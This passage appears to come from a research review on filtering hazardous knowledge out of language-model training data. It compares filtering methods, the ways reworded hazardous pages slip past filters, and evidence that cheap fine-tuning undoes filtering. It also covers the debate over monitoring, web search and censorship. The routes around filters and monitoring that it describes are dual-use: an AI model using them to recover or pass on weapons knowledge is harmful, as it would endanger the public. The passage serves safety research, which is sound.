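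It makes sense to try the search on a random 1% of a crawl first, to get a first estimate of how common hazardous rewrites are and see whether a full search is worthwhile. If the trial turned up 100 confirmed rewrites, the full crawl would contain at least about 10,000.

### Screening a developer's own rewrites

Developers have much more control over the text they rephrase themselves. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 hazardous pages, and a developer rewrites every page and trains on both versions. The filter catches 900 of the originals. It also catches 90% of the rewrites of those 900, but only half of the rewrites of the 100 pages it missed. The table shows how many hazardous documents remain in the corpus under these invented figures.

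| When the filter runs | Originals left | Rewrites left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after rewriting | 100 | 140 | 240 |
| Only before rewriting | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Before and after | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Before and after, deleting both versions if either is caught | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Running the filter again on the rewrites gives the developer a second chance to catch originals it missed, because a rewrite may score higher than its original. Running it again on the originals wouldn't help, since the same text gets the same score. To remove an original when its rewrite is flagged, the developer needs a record of which original each rewrite came from. With those records, screening only after rewriting would also leave 100 documents, but the developer would have paid to rewrite 900 pages and then discarded the rewrites.

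The filter of O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, so running it a second time would add little computation. But if builders delete pages in pairs, each false alarm removes two pages instead of one.

The same records would help anyone who downloads a rephrased dataset, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* shows that they require little tooling. Its corpus repeats some documents two to seven times, so the team scored each document once within each batch of files and used its identifier to copy the score to every duplicate. A source page's identifier could be used in the same way to copy a filtering decision to the page's rewrites.

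### Lowering the threshold

Lowering the classifier's threshold can catch more of the rewrites that reach it, without any search for their sources. It also removes more harmless text, mostly from neighbouring subjects.

The medical experiments in *DETER* give an idea of that tradeoff. The document filter removed a fifth of all tokens. In the largest model, this raised the loss on questions about medicine, the subject the team wanted to remove, by 1.27. The loss on biology questions rose by 0.44, about a third as much, and the loss on general questions hardly changed.

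Developers with a lot of computing power may be less willing to filter strictly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough computation, language models can do best with no quality filter. That result concerns quality, not hazard, but it suggests that large models can use text that developers now discard.

A developer could also offer two models, as Rathi and Radford suggest. The public would get the filtered model, and approved scientists would get a version trained further on the removed text. This would make a low threshold easier to justify, but someone would have to decide which scientists to approve.

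### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing only the hazardous tokens should reduce the loss of useful text, but labelling them is difficult. Although a language model can easily sort documents by subject, text with a label on every token is not readily available.

Rathi and Radford made the labels for their medical experiments with a sparse autoencoder. This tool separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They used an existing one for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. One Claude model described each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. The team kept 600 medical features after discarding those with unreliable descriptions.

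A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it, at four standard deviations above their average. The software then added any neighbouring tokens to which at least one medical feature responded at all, and repeated this until there were none left to add. This second step was meant to capture whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", where the strong response comes from one word.

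Running a model with 9 billion parameters over an entire corpus would cost too much, so the team used these labels to train a far smaller classifier. It combines a model that processes text left to right with one that processes it right to left, because the meaning of a word like "virus" may depend on what follows it. On web pages, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for one based on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues used to score documents.

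#### Compared with removing whole documents

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering spared biology better than document filtering did across thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Replacing medical tokens with a blank marker also made medical knowledge harder to restore. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained this way needed nearly nine times as many fine-tuning tokens to match an unfiltered model as one trained after document filtering.

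*DETER* later compared the two methods independently and found a smaller advantage for token filtering. At about 1 billion parameters, recovery took 230,000 tokens after token filtering and 100,000 after document filtering. Both filters removed 20% of the tokens. Token filtering did about 2.4 times as much damage to medical knowledge as document filtering, but also about 2.3 times as much to biology, the neighbouring science. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a document filter strong enough to do equal damage to medical knowledge might have damaged biology even more.

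Token removal had an unexpected benefit when Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions. Models trained on data with tokens removed refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many more ordinary requests. Models trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

#### With imperfect labels

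Random labelling errors weaken token filtering considerably, but coarse labels were less of a problem. Rathi and Radford had Claude label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of its sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse than those trained on token-level labels, and filtering with them still worked.

They also trained a larger classifier on labels from a small, weak one. The larger token classifier became more accurate than the one that supplied its labels, but a document classifier trained the same way became less accurate. This could matter for weapons-related text, where a developer may know that a paper is dangerous without having experts mark every dangerous sentence. The team cautions that sparse autoencoders for small models may lack suitable features in harder subjects.

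#### When a rewrite sits inside a longer page

Suppose a forum page has 3,000 tokens, of which 300 restate a removed paper. A document classifier gives the page one score, and the 2,700 harmless tokens may pull that score below the threshold. If the classifier does flag the page, the filter removes all 3,000 tokens. A token classifier can give only the restatement a high score, so the filter can remove it and keep the rest. Token filtering could therefore improve both recall and precision on such pages.

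Short passages are worth filtering out because a model can learn from them. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from French phrases scattered through English documents.

The method is less promising for rewrites in everyday language. Its classifier detects tokens that belong to a subject, and a plain description of a technical step may contain few of them. Nobody has tested the method on reworded text. When an entire page is a rewrite, the method also loses its main advantage over document filtering, because the page contains little harmless text to save.

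### How this gap compares with others

Some developers do not yet filter out weapons-related knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, lists the removal of duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection of individual harms to future work. Such a developer should build a filter for the original hazardous documents before trying to catch rewrites.

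Filtering can also fall short for reasons other than missed documents. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, announced in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had removed cybersecurity data from the training material. In its own tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81% with the restrictions and 90.5% without them, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, so catching every rewrite of a hacking manual would probably not have lowered the score much further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

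Fine-tuning is a larger gap for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners measured the resources that fine-tuning takes in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). A protein language model learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins, as an ordinary language model learns from text. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others on data without viral proteins. The broadest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins.

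Filtering worked, and its effect grew with model size. One test measured the rank correlation between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory results. In the largest model, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 and left the average for other proteins almost unchanged. Much of the effect came from one family, the retroviruses.

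The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences, which restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost 47 to 79 US dollars. The team estimates that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than 100 dollars.

These prices exclude the work of finding and preparing the data. Most protein sequences are public, but suitable hazardous text may be harder to collect. The team also trained only one model per setting, used a single model design, and measured performance on viral proteins in general rather than the ability to cause harm.

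Someone who has the removed papers and can fine-tune a model gains little from a few rewrites in the model's training data. Missed rewrites matter more when a user has neither the papers nor the skill to fine-tune and just asks the model. That is a good reason to test filters and keep source records, which take little work, but a weaker reason to search every crawl for rewrites, at least until a test shows that a filter misses many of them.

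*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes an alternative to filtering for developers who can't label all their data. When only half of the training data had labels, its removable modules kept much more of the target knowledge out of the rest of the model than filtering did. Developers may want to put some of the effort they would spend searching for unlabelled rewrites into methods of this kind, including the gradient masking of Shilov and colleagues.

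### Does filtering matter if models can search the web?

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. A model with a search tool can therefore look up hazardous information it didn't learn in training, and the tool may find a public rewrite as easily as a crawler does.

Sceptics conclude that filtering adds little. To stop a model from looking up and applying dangerous information, a developer has to monitor the model or train it to refuse. If those safeguards work, they also cover knowledge stored in the model, so the filter is redundant. Sceptics also expect capable models to work out much of the missing material from general chemistry and biology. Removing enough to prevent that would make the models far less useful to scientists.

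Defenders reply that safeguards sometimes fail, and that a filter makes them easier to enforce. Rathi and Radford argue that a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which gives a monitoring system more text to check. Such a model may also be worse at searching. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, but nobody seems to have tested whether this holds for large models. Such a test would do much to settle the dispute. If a filtered model with a search tool did as well on realistic tasks as an unfiltered one, the sceptics would be largely right.

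The evidence on whether models can work out missing knowledge is mixed. In the protein study, removing some viral families mostly affected performance on those families, and the models did not readily make up the loss from the remaining ones. However, fine-tuning on laboratory data for non-viral proteins recovered part of the lost ability to predict viral mutations. These models are far smaller than leading language models, and they don't reason in words.

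The lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance* has become more doubtful about filtering. In 2025, the team suggested that a model with a search tool would offer an attacker limited help, because the attacker could run the same searches. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, now considers that a mistake, having found that AI agents greatly speed up programming even for someone who can already program. O'Brien worries that the paper was "too rosy" and wants developers of open-weight models to invest in safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One commenter questioned whether any company treats filtering as a complete solution, and another had become more optimistic about filtering.

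Companies that run their models on their own servers can monitor use instead of filtering the training data, so the sceptics' case is strongest for them. Users of an open-weight model can switch monitoring off, which leaves filtering as one of the few obstacles, though it won't stop a determined user who has the right documents.

### The censorship objection

A system that can detect a dangerous idea in any wording could also detect a forbidden political one. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. Word lists can remove particular names and events from training data, while filters based on language models can remove abstract concepts and viewpoints. This kind of censorship is more thorough than a refusal added after training, because a model can't produce what it never learned unless someone supplies it later.

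Ball and Hackemann cite reports that Chinese AI companies already use keyword lists to help remove politically sensitive material from training data. The effects can spread beyond the companies that filter the data. Ball and Hackemann also cite evidence that Western models give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because state control has shaped the text available in that language.

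The objection is especially strong for rewrites. People who live under censorship often reword a banned text to get it past a word list. A search that finds restatements of removed documents would catch these reworded texts too, and it would work on accounts of a massacre as well as on descriptions of a pathogen.

One reply is that censors don't need this research. The same search methods already exist for detecting plagiarism and removing duplicates, and a government can ban a foreign model, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. Training a model on filtered data also takes resources that few organisations have, but those few include states and the largest AI companies, the actors that worry Ball and Hackemann most.

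A better answer is to limit what a filter may remove. A developer could publish the categories it filters, the share of documents it removes from each subject and the results of its tests on harmless text. Publishing the removed documents would give readers a guide to dangerous material, so independent auditors would have to inspect them in private. Ball and Hackemann recommend this kind of access, along with competition between models, so that no single developer's choices decide what people can learn. They do not want alignment research to stop. They also concede that nobody has a good answer when the state that would enforce such rules is itself the censor.
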